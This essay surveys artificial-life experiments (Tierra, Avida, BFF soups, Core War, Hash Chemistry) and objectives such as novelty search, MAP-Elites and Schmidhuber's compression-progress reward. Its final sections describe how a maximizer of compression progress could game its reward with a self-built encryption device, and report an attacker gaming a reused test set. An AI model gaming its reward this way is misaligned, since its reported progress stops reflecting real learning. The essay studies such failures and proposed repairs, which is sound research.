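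Tierra did not sustain indefinitely what Ray called open-ended evolution. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* lists it among the systems that did not reach the top class in a test of long-term evolution. Short programs also had a strong advantage. According to the University of Delaware's Messenger, the smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than Ray's original. Some much larger programs appeared, up to more than 23,000 instructions, but larger sizes quickly went extinct. A planner trying to make as many copies of a Tierran program as possible would have filled the memory with about 2,700 copies of the shortest one.

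### Avida and the need for small steps

In Avida, a later system, programs get extra processor time for performing logic functions. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used it in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), starting with a 50-instruction program that could copy itself but do no logic. They rewarded nine logic functions. The simplest doubled a program's speed, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree. The only logic instruction available was "not and", and EQU requires at least five of them, correctly arranged. The shortest program the researchers could write for EQU took 19 instructions.

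| Functions rewarded | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| EQU and six or seven simpler ones | 124 of 360 |
| EQU alone | 0 of 50 |

No particular simpler function was necessary, since EQU evolved at least once under each of the 36 reward schemes that left out one or two of them. But the programs needed to be rewarded for some simpler functions along the way. Even a harmful mutation could be a step toward EQU. In one population, a mutation disabled a simple function and cut the program's fitness by more than half, and the next mutation in that lineage produced EQU. When Lenski and colleagues reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared.

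A planner could write a program for EQU directly, without the intermediate programs, but evolution had to pass through them, and it took different routes in different populations. The first programs to perform EQU were between 49 and 356 instructions long. The variety was limited to how the programs worked, because the researchers had decided in advance which functions to reward. By the end of one run, the most common program performed all nine functions and could improve further only by copying itself faster.

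### Replicators that nobody wrote

Ray and Lenski both began with a hand-written program that could reproduce, but Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues began without one in *Computational Life* (2024). They filled a "soup" with 131,072 random strings of 64 bytes and treated each string as a program in BFF, a tiny language with ten instructions. The system repeatedly picked two strings at random, joined them, ran the result as one program that could overwrite itself, then split it and put the halves back. It had no score or goal. In 40% of 1,000 runs, programs that copied themselves took over the soup within 16,000 rounds.

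The objective of reproduction can therefore arise without anyone setting it, but it destroys variety at first. In one run, the researchers gave each of the soup's 8 million initial characters a unique tag. Without a replicator, about 3 million different tags would normally survive the random overwriting. Once a replicator spread, the number suddenly dropped and a few tags dominated. The study's complexity measure rises at that moment, but much of the rise is repetition. The measure takes the information in the individual characters and subtracts how hard the soup is to compress, so noise scores about zero and a soup full of copies of one string scores high.

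Variety can return later, especially when location limits which programs can interact. When the researchers put the programs on a two-dimensional grid and allowed only near neighbours to interact, replicators spread more slowly and several variants could coexist. In a similar experiment with the language Forth, one replicator covered the whole grid, then gradually evolved into slightly different competing programs.

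Whether replicators arise also depends on the programming language. In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, none arose in billions of executions, though hand-written ones spread readily. The shortest one that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues wrote was 60 bytes long, which may be too long to arise by chance.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs interact and modify themselves. A follow-up from an overlapping team, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), corrects part of this account. They built a detector in *BFF* that recognises a replicator before it takes over. The interacting soup went through about 5 million programs before the first replicator appeared. Uniformly random strings took 29 million, but random strings in which about half of the bytes were working instructions took only 450,000. Interaction is therefore not especially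 effective at producing the first replicator in BFF, but a replicator needs it to spread, and selection begins with that spread.

*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) added a reward for doing something besides copying. The experiment divided 524,288 random programs among 32 niches and assigned a polynomial to each niche. A program that computed its polynomial correctly got more chances to interact with others, but it still had to evolve its own way of copying itself. The first successful replicators filled all 32 bytes with copying code, and the number of solved tasks fell as they spread. More compact replicators later replaced them, leaving room for code that did arithmetic.

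Without contact between niches, programs solved nothing beyond the simplest class of polynomials. When 5% of interactions drew a partner from anywhere in the world, solutions to easy polynomials could serve as starting points for solving harder ones. Cicala and colleagues also gave each polynomial its own world, 32 times larger than a niche, but these populations failed on the harder tasks. Evolution therefore worked better with many connected niches than with one large population and one goal. However, the experimenters supplied all 32 niches, whereas in nature organisms create many of the niches themselves.

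### A test for evolution that keeps going

To compare such systems with nature, researchers need some way to tell whether evolution is still producing anything. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, proposed one. They divide a system into components, such as genotypes or families of species, and give each a counter that goes up by one for every time step in which the component exists. If aᵢ(t) is the counter of component i at time t, three statistics follow:

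- Diversity, D(t), is the number of components present.
- Mean activity is the sum of all the counters divided by D(t).
- New activity is the sum of the counters that fall in a narrow band, divided by D(t). The band lies just where a component has lasted long enough to suggest that it is useful and not merely lucky.

If a world contains three genotypes that have lasted 5, 20 and 35 steps, its diversity is 3 and its mean activity is 20.

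Some genotypes also persist by luck, so Bedau and colleagues compare a simulation with a "neutral shadow". Whenever an organism is born in the real run, a random member of the shadow population reproduces, and whenever one dies, a random member of the shadow dies. The shadow has the same mutation rate but no adaptation. Subtracting its activity from the real run's leaves the activity that natural selection explains.

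Their artificial example was Echo, a model by the computer scientist John Holland in which agents gather resources, fight, trade and exchange genetic material. For nature, they used two fossil catalogues, one covering 7,111 families of all kinds and the other 3,358 families of marine animals.

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bounded | zero | zero | neutral shadows, Echo at extreme mutation rates |
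| 2 | bounded | positive | bounded | Echo at moderate mutation rates with frequent interaction |
| 3 | unbounded | positive | bounded | the fossil record since the Cambrian |

Echo did produce adaptations, so the decisive difference from the fossil record was diversity. The number of fossil families kept rising over the long run despite mass extinctions, while the number of genotypes in Echo levelled off. This may be because the Echo worlds in the study had a single site with a fixed supply of resources. Bedau and colleagues suspected that no artificial system of the time belonged in class 3.

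The classification of nature is less secure than the table suggests. More recent rocks are easier to study, which exaggerates the rise in diversity, a bias palaeontologists call the pull of the present. The researchers also had no neutral shadow for the fossils, and instead assumed that any family successful enough to leave a trace was well adapted. Finally, their definition of "unbounded" requires a quantity to grow at least in proportion to time forever, which no finite record can establish. Under this definition, diversity that grew with the square root of time would count as bounded, even though it would increase without limit.

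Other critics have objected to the choice of components. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* points out that researchers have to choose them arbitrarily at the start, and that the statistics ignore old components that acquire new functions. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) still considers the test the best available, even though researchers rarely use it, but notes that it can't show whether new traits build on earlier ones.

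*Passing the ALife Test*, a paper cited in the simulated-ecology study *Diversity Evolution*, classified evolution in an artificial world named Geb as unbounded. If that result is right, a simulation can match the biosphere on these statistics. But the test counts the kinds that last and doesn't measure how different they are, so a world might pass it with an endless supply of rather similar creatures, far less varied than life on Earth.

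### An arms race that converges

If organisms are each other's environment, an arms race might be enough to keep evolution inventive. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Core War, a programming game from 1984. Programs called warriors share a circular memory, typically of 8,000 cells, and the last one running wins. A warrior can, for example, make many copies of itself or plant instructions in memory that kill any process that runs them.

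The objective rewards survival. In a battle between N warriors, N points are spread evenly over the time steps, and the warriors still alive at each step share its points. If one of two warriors dies halfway through, it scores 0.5 and the survivor 1.5. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote new warriors and modified existing ones. The search grouped warriors by how much memory they used and how many processes they started, and kept the best one it found in each group. Each round aimed to find a new champion that did well against all earlier champions together.

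With a fixed opponent, the method produced specialists. Kumar and colleagues evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written ones. As a group, the evolved warriors beat or tied 96.3% of the human-written ones, but a single evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9% on average.

They then ran the full arms race 96 times, each time starting from a different human-written warrior, and tested the champions against 317 human-written warriors that they had not used in training. Over successive rounds, champions beat or tied a growing share of these opponents. Champions from different runs also came to behave more alike, as measured by their scores against each of the 317 opponents. Their code remained about as varied across runs, as measured by the variance of a language model's numerical summaries of the text.

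Kumar and colleagues compare this to convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at similar traits by different genetic means. They stress that the effect is weak and shows up only in statistics over many runs. On the curve they fitted to the data, complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

Some of the convergence may come from measuring each warrior's behaviour by its list of scores. The scores show who won but not how, so two warriors with quite different tactics can look the same. If several warriors improved until they beat every opponent, their lists would become identical whatever tactics they used.

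The set-up also limits the arms race. Old champions never change, and each new one joins a growing list, so the objective changes less and less from round to round. When each new warrior had to face only the latest champion, the researchers found many cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A history of ten champions reduced the number of cycles by 77%. The longer history makes warriors more reliable, but the lost cycles may have helped keep different strategies in play. Kumar and colleagues suggest letting many agents evolve at the same time in a shared ecosystem, which would be closer to nature.

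Discover's *Lessons from a 28 Year-Long Evolutionary Experiment* reports that Lenski's twelve populations of bacteria also took many genetic routes to similar improvements, and that the environment determined where they ended up. Competition under the same conditions can thus produce organisms that vary greatly in their genes or code but much less in what they do.

### What grows in Hash Chemistry

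Most of these systems limit what can evolve, for example through a list of rewarded functions or a maximum program length. Hash Chemistry, a family of very small models, removes this limit by letting anything of any size compete. The models use a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a number that is always the same for that data but otherwise practically arbitrary. *Hash Chemistry* (Horiguchi and Sayama, 2026) reviews the family and extends its latest member.

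That model runs on a square grid whose cells are empty or have one of many types (1,000 in the standard version). Any connected group of filled cells counts as an individual. The program picks two filled cells at random, finds the groups they belong to and computes a hash score for each group. It then copies the higher-scoring group over the other, while some cells die or mutate. There are a million ways to fill two given cells and a billion ways to fill three, so some larger pattern nearly always scores higher.

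The model's earlier results seemed to combine continuing adaptation, diversity and unbounded growth in size. But Horiguchi and Sayama ran a new implementation for 20,000 steps, ten times as long as before, and individuals stayed at two or three cells on average on grids up to about 300 cells wide. New patterns still appeared throughout, with no clear sign of an end.

On larger grids, many runs instead produced a single connected structure that grew to tens of thousands of cells, filled about 65% of the grid and did most of the copying. Its success had little to do with its score. Because the program draws individual cells at random, a group with s of the N filled cells takes part in a contest with a probability of about 2s/N. A group of 100 cells among 10,000 takes part in about 2% of contests, and a group of two in only 0.04%. Larger groups therefore get more chances to copy, and copying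 can make them larger still. The edges of a small grid stop this by cutting off structures before they get big enough. When the researchers joined opposite edges so that the grid had no border, a giant structure took over in 29 of 30 runs, even on the smaller grids.

This growth is probably only an increase in size. Horiguchi and Sayama describe size as a deliberately simple stand-in for complexity. The giant is large because large things get copied more often, and nothing indicates that its parts do different jobs. The endless new patterns on small grids are not much more impressive, since a world of three-cell individuals can produce a billion patterns just by changing the types of the cells.

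The model does give some support to the idea that organisms diversify by becoming each other's environment. In another experiment, Horiguchi and Sayama sometimes computed a single hash score for both competitors together, so a pattern could beat one opponent and lose to another that was no better overall. Runs produced the largest number of distinct patterns when about 40% of contests worked this way. When every contest did, individuals stayed small and simple because no pattern had a lasting advantage to build on. Restricting contests to near neighbours let different regions evolve differently.

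### What the biosphere has that the simulations lack

Simulations may produce less variety than life on Earth because they are too small and too short. The paper on random Boolean networks cites estimates of about a trillion species of microbes and roughly 4 billion years of evolution. That is more than 7 million species for every program in the BFF soup. But the larger grids in Hash Chemistry produced a monopoly, so more room for the same rules can also reduce variety. The simulations also don't run out of possible states. The BFF soup contains 8 million bytes and therefore has 2^67,108,864 possible states, far more than it could ever visit.

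In nature, matter is conserved, so an organism can grow only by taking material from somewhere else. This constraint, which most programs lack, may help keep evolution going. *Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence* (Akhtyrchenko, Katsnelson and Ustyuzhanin, 2026) builds on a theory that traces biological complexity to frustration, meaning competing interactions that keep a system from settling into any one equilibrium. The researchers worked mainly with Flow-Lenia, a smooth relative of the Game of Life that conserves matter, and searched for settings that scored high on a formula for how unevenly the parts of a system behave over different spans of time. The high-scoring systems also showed more frustration. This fits the theory, but the researchers used the formula to select the settings, so the result doesn't show that conservation and frustration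 would keep evolution going by themselves.

Fixed rules may limit what these systems can produce. Bacteria once filled the air with oxygen, which killed many organisms and made animals possible. Life keeps changing the conditions for later life, whereas Avida's list of functions and Cicala's polynomials stay as the experimenters wrote them. *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* (2016) explores this idea using cellular automata (grid worlds like the Game of Life) with rules that change with the state of the system. The paper on random Boolean networks also found more sustained novelty in some networks with changeable rules, though constantly mutating rules did badly.

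This last explanation seems the most promising, because much of the variety in these experiments depended on niches. Tierra's programs created a few niches for each other, then didn't find new ones quickly enough to keep diversity growing. Cicala's programs did well in niches that someone had made for them. None of this proves that a world with the right rules would keep diversifying for billions of years. Ray pointed out that biology has only one instance of life to study, and on another planet the fastest copier might have spread everywhere and stayed.

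## Novelty as the objective

Selection for reproduction favours a new way of life only if organisms that live that way leave more descendants, so any variety it produces is a by-product. An experimenter can also reward difference directly. Lehman and Stanley (2008) introduced an algorithm that does this, called novelty search, in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*. Like other evolutionary algorithms, it makes altered copies of existing candidates and selects some of them to copy again. But it selects the ones whose behaviour differs most from what came before, regardless of how well they do at any task.

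### How novelty search works

Before the search starts, someone has to choose a behaviour descriptor, the list of measurements by which the algorithm decides whether two candidates differ. Lehman and Stanley's main test used simulated robots in a maze, and their descriptor was simply the place where a robot stood when its time ran out. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. It runs each new candidate and records its descriptor.
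2. It scores the candidate by its average distance from its nearest neighbours in the current population and in an archive of earlier discoveries.
3. It breeds from the candidates with the highest scores.
4. It adds a candidate to the archive if its score is above a threshold.

The score, or novelty, of a candidate x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

where μ₁ to μₖ are its k nearest neighbours and dist is the difference between two descriptors. The maze experiments used k = 15, but k = 3 is easier to follow. If a robot stops in a crowded corner and its nearest neighbours are 1, 2 and 3 units away, its novelty is 2. The first robot to enter a side corridor might be 20, 25 and 30 units from its nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 25 and the algorithm breeds from it. Some of its descendants will stop in the same corridor, and the novelty of stopping there soon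 falls. The formula is still in use. *Novelty-Based Generation of Continuous Landscapes with Diverse Local Optima Networks* (2026) applies it to generate varied landscapes for optimisation.

Lehman and Stanley expected novelty search to produce complexity as well as variety, because the number of simple behaviors is limited. A two-legged robot that has already fallen over in several ways can do something new only by staying upright for longer and, eventually, by walking. They suggested that even a checkers program might learn to beat a world-class opponent after it had tried all the different ways of losing.

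### The maze experiments

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, compared novelty search with goal-directed search as ways to evolve robots that could reach the exit of a maze. A small neural network steered each robot, using sensors for the distance to the walls and the direction of the exit. Both searches used the same evolutionary algorithm, but goal-directed search scored a robot higher the closer it stopped to the exit. As a control, they ran the algorithm with random scores. Each run tested up to 250,000 robots.

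The mazes were deceptive, especially the harder one. Dead ends led close to the exit, while the real route passed through places much farther from it. A robot at the end of a dead end scored well, and any small change that took it back out lowered its score.

| Maze | What the search rewarded | Runs that found the exit |
|---|---|---|
| Easier | New stopping places | 40 of 40 |
| Easier | Closeness to the exit | 40 of 40 |
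| Easier | Nothing (random scores) | 21 of 40 |
| Harder | New stopping places | 39 of 40 |
| Harder | Closeness to the exit | 3 of 40 |
| Harder | Nothing (random scores) | 4 of 40 |
| Harder, without two outer walls | New stopping places | 5 of 100 |
| Harder, without two outer walls | Closeness to the exit | 2 of 100 |

In the easier maze, novelty search needed 18,274 tests on average, while the goal-directed search, which rewarded closeness to the exit, needed 56,334. In the harder maze, the goal-directed search worked no better than random selection.

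The last two rows come from a version that let robots leave the maze. Novelty search then failed nearly as often as the goal-directed search, and the difference is not statistically significant. A robot that leaves the maze has endless empty space around it and can reach new places just by wandering off in a slightly different direction. In a closed maze, it can reach the remaining unvisited places only by learning to steer around walls, so novelty search produced skill when there was no easier way to reach somewhere new.

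### What counts as different

The descriptor also helped, because it recorded places and the robot's goal was to reach one. Lehman and Stanley also tried other descriptors in the closed version of the harder maze. When the descriptor was the robot's distance from the exit, novelty search succeeded in only 11 of 40 runs. This descriptor treats a robot in a dead end and a robot on the right route as the same if they are equally far from the exit, so the search may miss the useful one. Extra detail did little harm, since the search still found the exit about as quickly when the descriptor recorded 200 positions along each robot's path. The search took about three times as long when the descriptor recorded only which square of a four-by-four grid the robot stopped in.

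In another experiment, Lehman and Stanley evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged robot and used its position at every second as the descriptor. Over 50 runs, the robots from novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average in 15 simulated seconds, and the best walked 13.7 metres. Robots from a search that rewarded distance walked 2.88 metres on average, and the best walked 6.8. Here too the descriptor suits the task, because earlier robots soon cover the ground near the start and later ones have to go farther to end up somewhere new.

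A bad descriptor can make novelty worthless. Suppose a search rewards black-and-white images of 100 by 100 pixels for differing from each other pixel by pixel. Two random images differ in about half of the 10,000 pixels, and almost always in between 4,800 and 5,200. Two line drawings with 1,000 black pixels each can differ in at most 2,000, even if one shows a cat and the other a ship. The search will therefore favor static, and its most novel images will all look like the same grey noise to a person.

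No large collection of images could score much higher than static on this measure. The number of pairs that differ at a given pixel is highest when half of the images are black there and half are white, so among 1,000 images, the average difference between two of them can't exceed about 5,005 pixels. A maximizer of pixel difference could therefore fill its galaxy with static and score close to the maximum. An evolutionary search might take longer to produce static if it started with small networks that can only draw smooth shapes, but its reward would still favour noise.

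*A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026) treats this confusion of noise with novelty as a general weakness of optimising for novelty alone. Describing each image by the objects a viewer recognises in it would remove the confusion, because all static would count as one image, and the cat and the ship as two. But the objective would then depend on human judgement. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024) similarly conclude in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* that novelty search needs a good way of representing its results, and they take theirs from neural networks trained on large collections of images.

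Novelty search in the maze still has a simple objective, because recording where a robot stops takes only a line of code and no data about human preferences. But the people who wrote that line knew what the robot was for and which differences would matter. *Agent Spaces* (2021) points out that the diversity novelty search achieves depends on the beliefs of whoever sets it up.

Even with a sensible descriptor, novelty search may stop producing anything interesting. After finding the exit, it can keep producing robots forever that stop at slightly different coordinates and perhaps need ever more complex controllers to do it. Lehman and Stanley admit that a human observer would find this "underwhelming", and they leave the gap between complex and interesting behaviour to future research.

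### Minimum standards and local champions

One way to avoid worthless novelty is to let a candidate reproduce only if it meets a minimal criterion. In the maze without outer walls, the search could reject every robot that stopped outside the maze. The rest would then compete on novelty alone. But the criterion can't be too strict. If robots had to reach the exit before they could reproduce, probably none of the early ones would pass, and the search would have nothing to breed from.

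Lehman and Stanley took this idea from nature, where every lineage has to reproduce but organisms live in vastly different ways. Some animals prefer mates that look unusual, which rewards novelty almost directly. Lehman and Stanley also cite some biologists' view, which they call controversial, that strong selection can limit complexity by removing everything that departs from the current best design. They don't claim that evolution explicitly searches for novelty. But if evolution resembles a search for novelty with reproduction as the minimum standard, that standard has excluded a great deal of worthless variety, since most random arrangements of molecules can't meet it.

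Quality-diversity algorithms reward performance as well as difference. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes one called MAP-Elites, which holds many small contests so that very different candidates don't compete with each other, as bacteria and bears would in a single contest for speed. The user chooses a measure of performance, such as a robot's speed, and a few features, such as its height and weight. The features define a grid, and robots compete only within their own cell. One cell might hold tall, light robots and another short, heavy ones.

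The algorithm fills some cells with random designs. It then repeatedly picks an occupied cell, alters a copy of the design there and tests it. The altered copy takes the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or if the copy beats the occupant. A heavy robot therefore competes on speed only with robots of similar weight. *Digital Red Queen* also used this method to evolve Core War programs.

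Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on neural networks that take eight pixels as input and report whether there is an object on both the left and the right. The grid sorted the networks by connection cost and modularity. Over 20 runs, MAP-Elites filled more cells, and with better networks, than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, random sampling or a version of novelty search with local competition. It also found a better top network than the ordinary algorithm, although that algorithm searched only for the best network. The version of novelty search filled fewer cells than random sampling did, and Mouret and Clune didn't know why. They describe all these data as preliminary.

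They also traced the ancestry of four successful networks and found that the lineages had often passed through many parts of the grid. The best network in one cell could therefore become the starting point for a quite different kind of network in another cell.

The total that MAP-Elites tends to increase is easy to write down:

V = q₁ + q₂ + … + q_C

Here C is the number of cells and each q is the performance of the best design in one cell. V is a sum, like the objective that led a maximizer to fill every region with copies of one arrangement, but a second copy of a design adds nothing to V. Even a perfect maximizer of V would produce an excellent design for every cell it could fill. Like the objectives with diminishing returns, this one is simple and has a varied optimum.

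The grid also limits that variety. Mouret and Clune's had 262,144 cells (512 by 512), and once an algorithm has filled every cell it can, it can only improve the designs in them. People would also have to care about the features that define the grid. A galaxy with the fastest possible robot of every height and weight would have plenty of variety by this measure, but it might still be boring.

### Several measures at once in Lenia

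In *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking*, Lorantos and Spector (2025) tried to reward variety without giving evolution an outside task. They used Lenia, the model Flow-Lenia is based on. Lenia's patterns can move and maintain themselves much as living things do. A neural network condensed each pattern into a list of numbers, its descriptor, so nobody had to choose the features by hand.

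Lorantos and Spector ranked patterns by three measures. Homeostasis was high if a pattern's description changed little over time, distinctiveness was high if it was far from the population's average, and sparsity was high if the archive contained few similar patterns. One pattern dominates another if it is at least as good on all three and better on at least one. A new pattern ranked better when fewer archived patterns dominated it. Lorantos and Spector included homeostasis because they expected a search that rewarded only exploration to end up with patterns that explode or dissipate, much as the robots wandered out of the open maze.

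They ran this method 50 times for 2,500 generations and compared it with 50 runs that rewarded homeostasis alone. With all three measures, the variance of the final patterns' descriptions was 0.91% higher and their total mass was 0.73% higher. Both differences are statistically significant but tiny. The comparison was demanding because both versions ran inside a quality-diversity algorithm that already preserved variety.

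The patterns' compressed size, a rough substitute for Kolmogorov complexity, was 1.06% lower. Lorantos and Spector take this as a sign of more modular structure, but it could equally mean the patterns were slightly simpler. They also compared only the final populations, so the study doesn't show that the extra measures would sustain diversity over a long period. They left that question to later work, using tests such as the one by Bedau and colleagues.

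With a learned descriptor, nobody has to list the features by hand, but the resulting differences may not matter to people. Akhtyrchenko and colleagues observe that in methods of this kind, what counts as interesting is always either hand-tuned or learned. Their own formula is explicit, but it is still a choice about what to reward.

### The case against ambitious goals

The maze results led Stanley and Lehman to a much broader claim about discovery. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, they argue that people seldom achieve something great by setting it as a goal and measuring progress towards it, because the stepping stones, the earlier discoveries that make it possible, often look nothing like it. They compare this to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when people pull their fingers outward. To get free, people have to push their fingers together first, which seems to trap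 them more firmly.

*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that the more ambitious an objective is, the less its measure of progress helps in choosing a direction. *[Book Review] Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* gives the example of someone setting out to build a computer 1,000 years ago. That person would have had no reason to develop vacuum tubes, which engineers first used in radio and telephone equipment and later in computers.

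In the harder maze, a sensible measure of progress was useless, and a search that collected whatever was different found the way through. This result strongly supports one part of the argument. But Lehman and Stanley chose a maze that would mislead a goal-directed search, and they warn against concluding that novelty search is better in general. Novelty search also does not select for improvements to a solution once it has found one, so they suggest using an ordinary objective for the final tuning.

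The maze without outer walls is a bigger problem for the broad claim. Possible inventions are much less confined than stopping places in a closed maze, and most new combinations of materials or ideas are useless. A society that rewarded novelty alone might spend most of its time producing useless ones. The experiments are therefore better evidence that goals can mislead than that novelty is a good replacement for them.

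A misleading goal can sometimes be kept if it is divided into parts. In *Objectives Are All You Need*, Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023) split a similar maze into 4, 16 or 64 regions and added up a robot's progress towards the exit separately for each one. To choose a parent, the algorithm put the regions in random order, kept only the robots that did best in the first, then the best of those in the second, and so on. A robot that did unusually well in one region could therefore have descendants even if its total score was poor.

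All of the divided versions and MAP-Elites reached the exit, but a search with the undivided goal failed. The divided versions did better than MAP-Elites, even on measures of diversity that MAP-Elites was designed to increase. Dividing the score by location gives the algorithm some information about the maze, as Lehman and Stanley's descriptor did. But dividing it by time, with separate scores for different parts of each robot's journey, also worked.

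Dividing the goal also helped with a chess puzzle in which a knight has to visit every square exactly once. A tour that misses one square looks nearly finished but may be a bad starting point, because a complete tour can be completely different. With the goal split into 16 or 64 parts, the algorithm found longer tours than MAP-Elites did. Boldi and colleagues conclude that people may do better by breaking up their most ambitious goals than by abandoning them.

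History is harder to use as evidence than these experiments, because tracing computers back to vacuum tubes leaves out the curious projects that led nowhere and the ambitious goals that people did reach. Astronauts, for example, landed on the Moon eight years after President Kennedy made it a national goal. A defender of the argument could plausibly reply that large rockets already existed, so few stepping stones were missing. But if every planned success counts as too close to have been ambitious, the claim becomes almost impossible to test.

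The experiments also use searches without foresight, which judge each candidate by what it does now. A planner with a map of the harder maze would walk away from the exit for a while because it could see that the route led back. An agent without a map might have to make many odd discoveries before reaching an ambitious goal. The stepping-stone argument is therefore a good reason to expect variety while a maximizer is still exploring, but not afterwards.

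## Learning, compression and depth as objectives

In novelty search, an experimenter has to choose which differences matter, and a poor choice rewards random noise. Several researchers have looked for an objective that separates interesting novelty from noise without consulting people. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the best-known candidate, which is to reward agents for learning.

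### Reward for saved bits

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, describes an agent with two parts. A compressor stores everything the agent has ever sensed and done, and keeps looking for shorter ways to encode it. A controller chooses the agent's actions. Whenever the compressor improves, the controller receives a reward equal to the number of bits saved:

reward = C(old compressor, history) − C(new compressor, history)

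where C is the number of bits that a compressor needs to encode the whole history so far. This objective is simple, since the formula takes one line and uses no data about what people like.

Suppose the agent watches a signal of 1,000 bits. With rough, made-up numbers, four signals would earn these rewards:

| Signal | Bits needed before learning | Bits needed after learning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
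| Constant darkness | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Pure noise | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| A new 20-bit pattern, repeated 50 times | 1,000 | 50 | 950 |
| The same pattern the next day | 50 | 50 | 0 |

*Formal Theory of Fun and Creativity* (Schmidhuber, 2010) describes an agent that is rewarded for finding shorter encodings of its data. In Schmidhuber's terms, data are beautiful to an observer who can encode them briefly, and interesting only while the encoding is still getting shorter. Darkness gives the agent no reward because it is already about as compressed as it can be, and noise gives none because it contains no regularity to find. A repeating pattern looks like noise until the compressor finds the repetition. After that, the pattern stops producing reward, so the agent has to look for something else. Schmidhuber describes such an agent as inventing things that its model doesn't know yet but can easily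 learn.

Schmidhuber presented the idea in 2009 at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. The talk's title, as listed in an attendee's report in Discover, called compression progress the principle behind curiosity, creativity, art, science, music and humor. Schmidhuber also proposed it as the best and most moral goal for an AI. The clearest example was science, where Newton's law of gravity takes only a few symbols to write down but lets anyone who knows it record the paths of countless falling apples much more briefly. Schmidhuber thought music works similarly. A listener is tired of a song after hearing it ten times in a row and can't follow one with a completely unfamiliar rhythm and tonality, so the best choice lies in between. A joke connects familiar ideas in a way that makes the whole shorter to describe than its parts. Schmidhuber also recalled grinning in the mirror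 at each small improvement while learning to juggle.

Unlike novelty search, the theory explains why people can find both the obvious and the incomprehensible boring. But most of the evidence was anecdotal, and Schmidhuber was still proposing experiments to test whether people's enjoyment peaks when their predictions improve fastest. The theory also excludes some awkward cases, such as loving a song because it recalls a first kiss, which Schmidhuber counts as a different kind of reward.

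### The encryption device

Yudkowsky was in the audience. In the question session he agreed that science compresses data, but described something that would earn far more reward:

1. A device chooses a random key of, say, 256 bits and keeps it hidden.
2. It encrypts a very regular message, such as a million alternating 0s and 1s, and shows the agent the result. This looks like noise, so the agent's compressor has to store all million bits.
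3. The device reveals the key. The compressor can now replace the million bits with the key and a short instruction to encrypt the alternating message with it, which takes perhaps 300 bits.
4. The agent receives a reward of about 999,700 bits, and the device chooses a new key.

The agent can build the device itself, because it still won't know each key in advance. Schmidhuber's agent gets bored with data that it can already compress and with data that it expects never to compress. It won't get bored with the messages, because it can't compress each new one yet but knows that it soon will.

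The device is also close to the best possible source of reward. In the long run, an agent can't save more bits than it has taken in, and the device lets it save 99.97% of them, so no branch of science could do noticeably better. A maximizer of compression progress would therefore do only as much science as it needed to build devices, sensors and memory on a large scale, and then watch noise turn into alternating digits for as long as it could.

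This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The counterexample applies to the strong proposal that compression progress could be a powerful AI's only goal. It doesn't refute Schmidhuber's account of why children and scientists explore, because children and scientists rarely have access to such a device. Schmidhuber also described curiosity as a useful addition to an agent's other goals, especially where outside rewards are rare.

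### Attempts at repair

Designers could give each source of data diminishing returns, so that the device soon yielded very little reward. But they would have to define when two sources are the same, and the agent could keep changing the cipher, the message or the device. They could instead reward only progress that the agent didn't expect, by subtracting the expected gain from the actual one. An agent with accurate expectations would then get zero reward on average whatever it did, so it would have no reason to do science either.

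Changing how the objective treats computation doesn't help much. A perfect compressor would get no reward from the device because it would decode the encryption immediately, but it would get no reward from anything else either, because it can never improve. The objective only works for learners with limited computing power, and encryption can fool those learners. Schmidhuber also gives a version of C that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so halving the time reduces C by one bit. Even if decoding a message took a billion steps, this would add only about 30 bits to C. A penalty proportional to computing time could make matters worse, because decrypting a message with a known key takes much less computation than discovering a law of nature.

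The most promising repair rewards only knowledge that is useful beyond the data the agent chose to look at. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, score progress on a fixed test set that the agent can't choose, change or inspect. If E is the model's error on this test, the agent earns the drop in E at each step and loses reward whenever E rises. All the intermediate terms cancel, so

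total reward = E at the start − E at the end

For example, if the error goes from 5 to 4, then up to 4.5 and down to 3, the rewards are 1, −0.5 and 1.5, which add up to 2, the overall drop from 5 to 3. The encryption device earns no reward because its keys don't help on the test. The terms in Schmidhuber's formula don't cancel this way because the history that both compressors encode keeps growing and the agent decides what to add to it.

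Mittal and Gupta tested rewards for learning progress on small grid puzzles. Measured progress was about 40 times as high on data the learner had selected as on a sealed test. If the reward ignored negative progress, a learner could earn it repeatedly by forgetting and relearning the same thing. When the experimenters kept reusing a small test and reporting the score, an attacker improved the score in all 20 runs without learning anything general. Releasing less information prevented this.

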